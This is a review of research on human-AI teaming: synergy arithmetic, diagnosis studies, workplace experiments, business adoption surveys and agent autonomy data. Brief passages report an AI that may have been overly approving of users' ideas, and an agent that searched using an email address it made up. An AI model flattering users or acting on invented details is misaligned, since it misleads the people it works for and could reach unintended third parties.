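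Both pairs do better than the person alone, who would get 800 right. The AI's advice corrects 144 of the person's errors in the first pair and 108 in the second, and introduces 32 new errors in each. The second pair has augmentation without synergy, which is the usual result in both meta-analyses.

The figure of 2.25 is the AI's odds of being right, 9 to 1, divided by the person's, 4 to 1. If the AI improves to 99 percent, its odds become 99 to 1 and the required ratio rises to almost 25. The person could then rescue 8 cases and spoil 198. Even if they rescued all 8, spoiling 9 of the 198, less than 5 percent, would make the result worse.

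The arithmetic is the same whichever member is stronger. If the person were right 90 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the pair would have to accept the AI's good corrections at more than 2.25 times the rate of its bad ones. This condition alone therefore doesn't explain why pairs did better in 2024 when the person was the stronger member. A likely reason is that a person nearly always made the final decision, so the stronger member also chose which answer to accept.

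It also matters how much the AI's errors overlap with the person's. If the person also got all 100 of the AI's missed cases wrong, they could not correct any of them. So a partner who makes different mistakes can be more useful than a slightly more accurate one who makes the same mistakes.

Dividing the work can prevent much of the spoiling. Suppose the AI can pick out its 200 least certain answers, and these include 60 of its 100 errors. The person decides those 200 cases and leaves the other 800 to the AI, which gets 760 of them right. If the person gets 80 percent of the 200 right, the total is 920. This beats the better of the two earlier pairs and takes the person a fifth of the time. But the cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for the person. The AI would have gotten 70 percent of them right, so anyone who does worse than that should leave them to the AI.

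### The "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven studies of medical diagnosis. In each, doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. Some of the AI systems were real and others simulated. The last two columns below, calculated from the published counts, include only cases where the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors rescued | Correct AI answers spoiled |
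|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 223 (91%) | 238 of 284 (84%) |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 83 (86%) | 102 of 173 (59%) |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 485 (85%) | 649 of 1,025 (63%) |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 397 (85%) | 350 of 534 (66%) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 635 (78%) | 345 of 519 (66%) |
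| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,494 (64%) | 251 of 1,078 (23%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 50 (90%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |

Only the last three, in which the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, achieved synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, the pair's accuracy fell between the two, and spoiled cases outnumbered rescues.

Campagner and colleagues argue that a strong AI can prevent synergy because people who rely on it too much stop correcting it. They call this a "dominance trap". They are especially concerned about "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict that someone goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows that this person has just broken a leg will predict better.

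The counts suggest instead that the four studies without synergy lacked it because doctors relied on the AI too little. Doctors in these studies were still correcting the AI, keeping their own correct answer at least 85 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. But they also kept their own wrong answer in 59 to 84 percent of the cases where the AI was right. In the study of growths in the bowel, by contrast, doctors corrected the AI in a smaller share of cases than in any other study, but achieved synergy because they replaced so few of its correct answers with wrong ones.

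Encouraging these doctors to question the AI more would probably have lowered their scores. Automation bias is well documented, though, so people may well trust AI too much in other settings. Campagner and colleagues recommend, among other things, that people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. All seven studies already had the doctors do this, and it may have made them more attached to their first answers.

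Their other suggestions fit the counts better. An AI could show how reliable each answer is, or give no advice when it is likely to be wrong. Users could also practise on examples of its errors. These measures would help people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, which matters more than how much they trust it overall.

People also sometimes change an answer that the AI agrees with. In the X-ray study, doctors abandoned 16 correct answers that the AI had agreed with and fixed 10 wrong ones that it had also agreed with, a net loss of 6. To beat the AI alone, a team needs rescues minus spoiled cases to exceed any such loss. In this study, 45 rescues minus 9 spoiled cases left 36, well above the loss of 6.

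### Two field experiments

Diagnosing a scan takes one decision, whereas much office work involves producing something over several hours. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) studied such work at Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day developing ideas for their own part of the business, such as nappies or toothpaste. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who did not know who had used AI then rated the results.

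| | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Chance of a top-10% rating |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The AI also seemed to replace some of the knowledge a colleague would bring. Working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Two people with AI produced ideas of about the same average quality as one person with AI. They may have been more likely to produce an outstanding idea, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

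People in the experiment were better at choosing their best idea without AI. Everyone came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50 percent of the time, and people with AI about 37 percent. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have been too approving, or that people knew ideas less well if they had developed them with its help. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average because all five were better to start with.

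This is good evidence of augmentation but can't establish synergy, because nobody tested the AI alone. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, so the AI might have done nearly as well by itself, though they may have contributed a great deal through their instructions and choices.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested an AI that was closer to a teammate. In October 2024 they gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and randomly paired each with another person or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Both partners could see the same workspace, chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures. The agent could do everything a person could except submit the finished advertisement. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had, but about 95 percent of those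 with an agent guessed correctly.

People working with an AI agent produced 50 percent more advertisements per worker than people working with a human partner. Raters scored their text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images about 0.1 points lower. Their advertisements were more alike. They sent more messages but made 73 percent fewer edits to the text, so they were directing the work more and doing less of it themselves.

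Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared nearly five million times. The two kinds of team did equally well overall in clicks, cost per click and how long people read the report. Better text attracted slightly more clicks, but this advantage did not show up in the overall comparison.

The main result is per worker, and two people together still made more advertisements than one person with an agent. By total output, the agent was worth about half a human partner, which is useful for an employer deciding whether to hire someone. But the experiment didn't test people or agents working alone, so it can't establish augmentation, let alone synergy. A person alone might also have made more advertisements than each member of a human pair, because they wouldn't have had to discuss them with anyone.

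Results also varied with how people talked to their partners. In human pairs, friendly conversation went along with more advertisements. With an AI agent, people who stuck to the task made more and better advertisements than those who chatted more. Ju and Aral did not assign people to a style of conversation, so those who stuck to the task may also have been more capable or more used to AI. Both experiments used models that are now more than two years old, and the weakness with images in particular may not apply to current ones.

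### Whether a single session measures teaming

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, an AI gave its input and a person then decided. Most of these systems were therefore tools rather than teammates, so the average of −0.23 is mainly evidence about how people take advice, not about work in which a person and an AI keep responding to each other.

The people in the experiments also had little chance to get used to the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, people had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Under those conditions, people can learn very little about when the AI is wrong, however careful they are. Only 10 of the 74 studies let people learn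 the right answers as they went along in any condition.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback on the right answers | 272 | −0.17 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 |
| Explanations from the AI but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 |

One plausible reason why explanations might help only with feedback is that they can make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who cannot check it. With feedback, people can learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. For example, someone who had seen the image classifier mistake a husky for a wolf because of the snow would know to distrust it the next time snow appeared in its explanation. In the example with 1,000 cases, if this learning cut the spoiling rate from 40 to 20 percent, the number of right answers would rise from 876 to 912 without any improvement in the AI.

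The evidence for this is still thin. No study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its margin of error includes zero. Berger and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. In the three studies that published case-by-case data, they found that people learned to follow a better AI more closely over time, but only where they had useful information to learn from.

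Learning of this kind depends on how soon people find out whether they were right. An engineer knows within minutes whether an outage is over, but someone who picks a new toothpaste to develop may wait years, and by then too many other things will have affected sales to tell whether the choice was right. An update to the model can also make what people have learned outdated.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes a longer study, in which an agent spent five months with more than 20 teams at a large technology company. Its tasks included friendly conversation and background coordination. The setting was much closer to real teamwork, but the researchers deployed the agent mainly to explore designs and gather reactions. They didn't compare the teams with people alone and AI alone, which a test of synergy requires.

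### Why keep a person involved if the AI scores higher

If the AI alone does better than the pair, the simplest way to improve the score is to remove the person, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. The useful comparison is then between a person with AI and a person without it. A hospital that must have a doctor make each diagnosis should care much more about augmentation, which the experiments support, than about synergy.

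An AI's score also measures its performance only on the cases in the test. In practice, the AI may be used on cases unlike those, and a person may have information it lacks, as the engineer did about the database. Whether this justifies involving a person depends on how often it happens and whether the person notices.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer to score against. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of planning a city and allocating health care, where people disagree about the goal itself. An AI might predict better than any planner how a new road would affect traffic, but that doesn't settle how much extra noise the residents should put up with. The residents have a claim to take part in that decision even if their involvement makes the plan less efficient.

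Turchi and colleagues also argue that an evaluation should consider whether people keep their skills and autonomy, and whether anyone can trace and defend a decision. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't require a person to have the last word on every case. Approving everything the AI recommends doesn't preserve skills or real accountability, and a doctor who often overrules correct answers keeps using their skills but harms patients.

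People can often do more good by setting the goals, deciding the cases the AI is unsure of and checking a sample of the rest, with some unaided practice to keep up their skills. If a hospital records the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer, the final diagnosis and what later turned out to be true, it can count how often doctors corrected a wrong AI answer and how often they replaced a right one with a wrong one. If doctors keep introducing more errors than they correct for one type of scan, the hospital could let the AI's answer stand for that type unless the doctor can point to something the AI did not know.

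## How narrow the use of AI is in 2026

Someone who calls AI narrow may mean that it can do only one kind of task, that people use it for few kinds of work, or that people give it little freedom where they do use it. One of these can be true without the others. A hospital that accepts an AI system's answer as final for one type of scan gives the system a lot of freedom, but only for that task. The furniture shop's owner could take a model that writes software and translates contracts, use it only to sort the morning's email, and approve every label. The model would be general, but the owner would be using it for one kind of work and giving it little freedom.

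### The War College's four scales

In *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* (2023), Adams, Shuford and three other students at the US Army War College described most AI applications of the time as narrow. General James Rainey, who headed the Army's Futures Command, had asked which uses of human-machine teaming would be feasible, militarily relevant and ethically acceptable through 2040. The students decided that one scale could not describe these uses and proposed four scales instead.

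| Scale | One end | Other end | Most applications in 2023 | Forecast for many military systems by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | No conversation, as in the Uber driver's app | Conversation, as with ChatGPT | Not social | Social |
| Autonomy | Human in the loop, as in the Army's artillery data system | Human out of the loop, as with fully autonomous weapons | In the loop | Well on the way to on the loop |
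| Capability | One specific application, such as face recognition | Many tasks at once, such as digital intelligence analysis | One task | Many tasks |
| Robotics | Nothing to touch, as with Alexa | A physical robot, such as the four-legged Spot | Well short of robotic | Much more robotic |

The students placed applications on the scales through structured group discussion and did not count systems, so their result is an informed judgment about 2023. They rated their confidence as moderate and said they were not experts on the subject.

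The students were right to separate capability from autonomy. The Patriot missile system has one job, but it can do that job while a person only watches. Their definition of narrow AI, "designed for one specific application", is less helpful because it covers both what a system can do and what someone built it for. In older systems the two were usually the same, since a face-recognition system can only recognize faces. The students used ChatGPT as their example of a social interface and a different example for broad capability.

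### What leading models can do

Leading models are no longer narrow in capability. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) includes a chart of AI use by American firms that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew from official survey data. The same model powers OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). OpenAI's examples of their work include watching for flats to rent, rearranging volunteers' shifts and helping to build a website (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

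Anthropic's models are just as general. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts Claude's output into more than 30 kinds, including recipes, academic papers, database queries and games. Claude also wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely autonomously for 11 days, according to an announcement accompanying Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

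Many AI systems in use still do only one task, such as spotting growths during a colonoscopy. But leading models are no longer limited to one task, so that limit can't explain why an organisation uses one for only a single task.

### How many firms use AI, and for what

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. In health care and social assistance, the share rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent. That sector includes small dental practices as well as large hospitals, and each business counts once, so the sector's figure is weak evidence about hospitals.

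In the next round, the share answering yes fell to 24.2 percent, while the share who did not know rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent. The Bureau had just replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, following an executive order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has established that the new name caused the uncertainty. Because the question changed and yes answers fell by only 0.4 points, the result is poor evidence that use is declining.

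An earlier change to the question matters more for comparing years. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, and about 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes in September 2025. Willison reports six-survey averages by October 2026 of 40.7 percent for firms of that size and 23.3 percent for firms with one to four employees. Some of the apparent rise since 2025 comes from the broader question, but the share among the largest firms also rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 under the broader wording.

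A firm that used AI once in two weeks to write an advertisement counts as a user. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, therefore looked at how firms use AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, and those firms had 32 percent of all employees. Of these firms, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, more than the 18 percent that used it in a business function, so some use was informal.

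Other surveys find many more users, partly because they ask different firms, but they also find that most firms make limited use of AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. It found that 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

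AI use also varies by industry. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) cites OECD figures showing that 20.3 percent of firms in the organization's mostly rich member countries, and 52.1 percent of large firms, used AI in 2025. Use was highest in industries such as information technology, finance and professional services, and still low in construction, transport, warehousing, hotels and restaurants.

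### Where agents work

Software engineering makes up a large part of AI agents' work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

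Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found a much wider spread. They asked developers about 69 agents in service or in trials, and counted 26 fields of work. An agent could belong to several fields, and 48 percent were used in technology, 44 percent in finance and banking, and 42 percent in corporate services.

These results are compatible because Anthropic counted actions while Pan and colleagues counted systems. If a coding agent reads and edits files 500 times in a day and an insurance agent looks up five policies, each counts as one system, but the coding agent makes 99 percent of the tool calls. So organisations are trying agents in many fields, but one field still produces about half of the activity.

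The range of uses is widening. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent between October 2025 and April 2026, while the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled, from about 10 to 20 percent. In the company's ordinary chat product, the ten most common tasks fell from 24 percent of use in November 2025 to 19 percent in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), though part of that fall may come from programmers who moved their work elsewhere.

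OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the number of people using its agent Codex at customer companies had grown 108-fold in legal jobs, 41-fold in sales and 5-fold in engineering since February. Such multiples are easiest to reach from a very small base. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI and outside economists, found that in June the average legal worker at a customer company still produced only 1.9 percent of their AI output with the agent, compared with 26.8 percent for the average engineer.

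Workers also think AI could do more of their work than they give it. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, respondents estimated that AI could do a larger share of their tasks alone than Anthropic saw people in their occupations doing with Claude. This is only suggestive, because the respondents used AI more than most people and nobody does every task that belongs to their occupation.

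### How much freedom agents get

Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, of whom 86 had a system in service or in a trial. Of the 60 among those 86 who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68 percent said ten at most and 47 percent said fewer than five.

The researchers also interviewed the teams behind 20 agents. In 16 cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helped clinicians get insurance approval for treatment always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. It worked out how to do each step but couldn't choose a different goal. Another agent, for software outages, could write bug reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. Only one of the 20 could explore without such constraints, and it did so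 in an isolated test environment.

Pan and colleagues collected these answers between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks and events. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents probably get more freedom today because the models behind them have improved greatly.

Anthropic's data from around the turn of the year point the same way. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73 percent of tool calls, and only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in this sample. The 73 percent is an upper bound because Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic also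 could not see any checks customers made after the agent finished.

People were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Approving each action becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so agents tend to get more freedom on long, difficult work than on small edits.

Most stretches of independent work in Claude Code are short. The median turn was about 45 seconds. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or has been told to stop.

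People with 750 sessions of experience let Claude run without any manual approval in more than 40 percent of sessions, about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, while those who approve every action have little need to interrupt because they can refuse an action instead.

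Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but they show only that experienced users were watching some of the time, not how carefully those users watched the other 91 percent of turns. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Auto mode has since become the default, so these figures probably understate how much freedom Claude Code gets now.

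### Who decides what

The number of steps an agent takes is only one measure of its freedom, since an agent can take a hundred steps toward a goal someone else chose. Anthropic therefore counted decisions in its June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people. It divided the decisions into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). In the outage, turning off the new payment feature instead of restoring the old version was a planning decision, and choosing which command to run was an execution decision.

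On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. The agent took around ten actions per instruction, but about eight when the person kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning. Coding agents therefore have a lot of freedom over methods and much less over goals.

Claude also rated how well each user seemed to know the task, from novice to expert. The rating did not depend on programming skill, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing the programming language. Success was "verified" if the person appeared to achieve their aim and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing software tests.

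| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per instruction | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per instruction | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

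Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough. Being a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, so the difference in success is less likely to come from experts choosing easier tasks. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user may look more expert when a session goes smoothly, which would exaggerate the difference.

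### Personal agents

Personal agents can do a very wide range of tasks but have little freedom over the ones that matter most. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them in December to anyone who pays $20 a month. They run continuously on their own computer in the cloud and can use more than 10,000 add-ons, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026). If a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, the agent can notice this, read the shop's price-matching policy and prepare a refund request, but it sends the request only after the user approves. Each payment also needs approval, and the agent can draft an email and wait for permission to send it.

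Such an agent works at a high level on the ten-level scale from 1978 when it gathers information, and at level 5 when it spends money. That matches what people say they want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work situations. Many were willing to let AI do a large part of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

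OpenAI is already trying to reduce the number of permission requests. PYMNTS quotes the company as saying that Dots are now less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, but still check before important actions. This makes sense if approval fatigue is the main danger, but it works only if the agent correctly judges which actions are important and how far an earlier permission extends. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying subscribers, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them use Dots or what they let Dots do.

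### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concluded in February that models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice, and it offered three pieces of evidence for this "deployment overhang".

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew steadily and did not jump with each new model, so Anthropic inferred that existing models had already been capable of longer work. But improvements to the product and changes in who was using it could also produce a steady rise. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users was doubling.

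Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of times staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It is encouraging that Claude Code succeeded more often as staff gave it more freedom, but these figures don't measure how much more freedom they could have given it.

The last piece of evidence compares real use with tests by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in real use lasted about 42 minutes. METR's figure measures a task's difficulty by the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the model ran, so the ratio between them doesn't show how much of the model's capacity people were using. If a model can do five hours of human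 work in 20 minutes, a 20-minute turn may already use all the capacity that METR measured.

The conditions also differ, since METR's tests have no users who interrupt and no real consequences. The five-hour figure also refers to tasks that the model completes half the time. That success rate is a poor reason to stop supervising a model, as it would be for an employee. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, but still takes them as a sign that the freedom models are given lags behind their ability.

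A fairer comparison would use human working time on both sides. Johnston and colleagues come closer to this with an automated estimate of how long an experienced person would need for each request to Codex. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of individual users sent at least one request in a month that would take a person eight hours or more. That share has since risen to 25.6 percent. The share who sent at least one request that would take an hour or more rose from 35.4 percent to 70.2 percent in May 2026. Some users are therefore using up any overhang quickly. However, the estimates are based on the text of the requests, so they measure what people asked for and not whether Codex managed it. A user also needs only one large request a month to be counted.

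A better reason to believe in the overhang is that the same model gets different amounts of freedom in different products. Anthropic scored autonomy from 1 to 5 and found that its Sonnet models had 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in its other products. Across all models, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in those other products, while the median Claude Code session contained one instruction. People may expect different things from each product, but differences in ability can't explain a gap within the same model.

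Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in concluding that models can handle more freedom, because customers who believe this have reason to delegate more, which earns the companies more money. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action. This interest doesn't disprove the overhang, and Pan and colleagues, who mostly work at universities, also found that developers deliberately limited their agents. But the evidence that models have unused ability to finish tasks is much stronger than the evidence that they can do so reliably without supervision.

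### Which way the trend runs

People are using AI more broadly and giving agents more freedom, but unevenly. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. But Johnston and colleagues found in June that the typical user outside OpenAI had changed their use of AI much less than the company's own staff had.

| | Personal accounts | Customer organisations | OpenAI staff |
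|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Share of AI output that came from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The second row is much higher than the first because agents produce far more text than chatbots do, and because a few people use them heavily. In any one week, more than a quarter of OpenAI's staff ran five or more agents at once, while most people elsewhere ran one at a time. According to OpenAI, the heaviest-using tenth of companies produced 2.6 times as much AI output per user as typical companies in January, and 8.3 times as much by June.

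Armed forces publish few figures of this kind. The uncrewed jet that an F-22 pilot commanded in October had more freedom than Adams and colleagues saw in most applications in 2023, but this was only a test. The War College students expected several changes by 2040, and the first to arrive, at least in civilian models, have been the ability to converse and broad capability.

OpenAI's staff are unusual because they know the models well and can use them without limit, but their experience suggests that narrow use can end quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used its agent, Codex. By early April, Codex produced about 20 percent of such teams' AI output. Within another month, during a company-wide effort that included training sessions, it produced about 75 percent.

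## Why the use of AI stays narrow

Most organisations can buy the agent that OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters adopted so quickly, but they still use it for very little. Proposed explanations for the difference include the mistakes AI makes, the effort of checking its work, the local knowledge it lacks, the risk that it will do something nobody authorised, and law and habit. These explanations call for different remedies. A company held back mainly by AI's mistakes can wait for a better model, but waiting may not help for a long time if the main barrier is that nobody has written down how the company works.

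### Four limits from 2022

In 2022 the National Academies listed four weaknesses that made AI unfit to work alone in many complex and novel situations: brittleness, perceptual limitations, hidden biases, and no model of causation. A brittle system does well on familiar cases but fails when conditions change slightly. A system without a model of causation may learn that two things occur together but can't work out what would happen if someone changed one of them.

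*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on brittleness and perception. The exam, made at Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family is based on a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026.

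The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, and reached 100 percent when one correct answer in four tries was enough. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent, and the weakest of the five scored 80.5 percent. These models could nearly always answer correctly, but they didn't do so every time. This brittleness is milder than the kind the National Academies described, but it still matters to someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, because a successful trial run doesn't guarantee that the next one will succeed.

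Perception is still a weakness. Visual questions accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on these than on text questions. Because the researchers picked questions that a model had already answered incorrectly, the scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, also reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam within six months.

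Robots are much further behind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks. This helps explain why hotels, warehouses and building firms use little AI. It doesn't explain why an insurer that works entirely with documents would use AI for only one of them.

AI's lack of a model of causation is probably the limit that has weakened most. Companies already use agents to find the causes of outages, which is a causal problem. Only 8 of the exam's 544 questions concern cause and effect, which suggests that current models seldom get easy questions of this kind wrong, although the researchers may have written few of them.

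Hidden bias is harder to judge because a high score doesn't rule it out. A system that screens job applicants may be right about most of them and still rate equally good applicants from two groups differently. A manager who approves its recommendations one at a time won't see the pattern. Someone has to compare the results for hundreds of applicants, so hidden bias is a better argument for regular audits than for having a person approve each case.

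### How small errors add up

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, then all of them succeed with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step tenfold lets an agent take ten times as many steps at the same overall reliability. This would explain why developers stop agents after a few steps, and why a model that does very well on a short test does worse than expected over a whole working day.

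The same reasoning applies to the length of tasks. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 referred to tasks that the model completes half the time. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work, the length of task it can complete with reliability *r* is

*T*(*r*) = *T*(50%) × ln(1/*r*) / ln 2.

For a model that completes five-hour tasks 50 percent of the time, the formula gives a task length of about 1.6 hours at 80 percent and just over 4 minutes at 99 percent. Margondai and colleagues, citing Ord (2025), report that task length falls by a factor of about four between 50 and 80 percent, slightly more than the formula's factor of three. The figure for 99 percent is much less certain, but it suggests that a model can seem capable of an afternoon's work and still need a person every few minutes.

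Both calculations assume that errors are final, but agents can often repair them. If an agent gets 1 percent of its steps wrong but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those errors before they do any damage, only one step in a thousand fails for good. The agent then completes 90 percent of its 100-step tasks instead of 37 percent, the same improvement it would get from making a tenth as many errors.

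*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that differed in this ability. The researchers built a simulated online shop for computer parts and gave models 150 customer-support tasks. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled as one word. Three models searched for the two-word name, found nothing, and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same search, reasoned that the empty result was odd, and searched by product name instead.

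In another task, the same model searched for a customer using an email address it had made up. The search failed, so it tried a different method. If it had instead sent a message to a made-up address that happened to belong to somebody, it would have had no sign that anything was wrong and no reason to try again.

Errors also tend to cluster, so the formula can underestimate how many tasks an agent completes. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in 95 percent of tasks, but in the other 5 percent it misunderstands the request and gets a fifth of the steps wrong. Its average success per step is still 99 percent, but it completes 95 percent of its tasks, however long they are. But an agent that has misunderstood the request is unlikely to repair the result, because each step looks correct to it.

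The best model Ritchie and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 percent of the tasks in December 2025. They think such failures explain why most of the developers surveyed by Pan and colleagues let their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervened. That explanation was reasonable for 2025, but those models are now a year old. Errors also can't explain why Anthropic's Sonnet models had more freedom in one product than in others, or why people intervened less on the most complex tasks, where errors should be most common.

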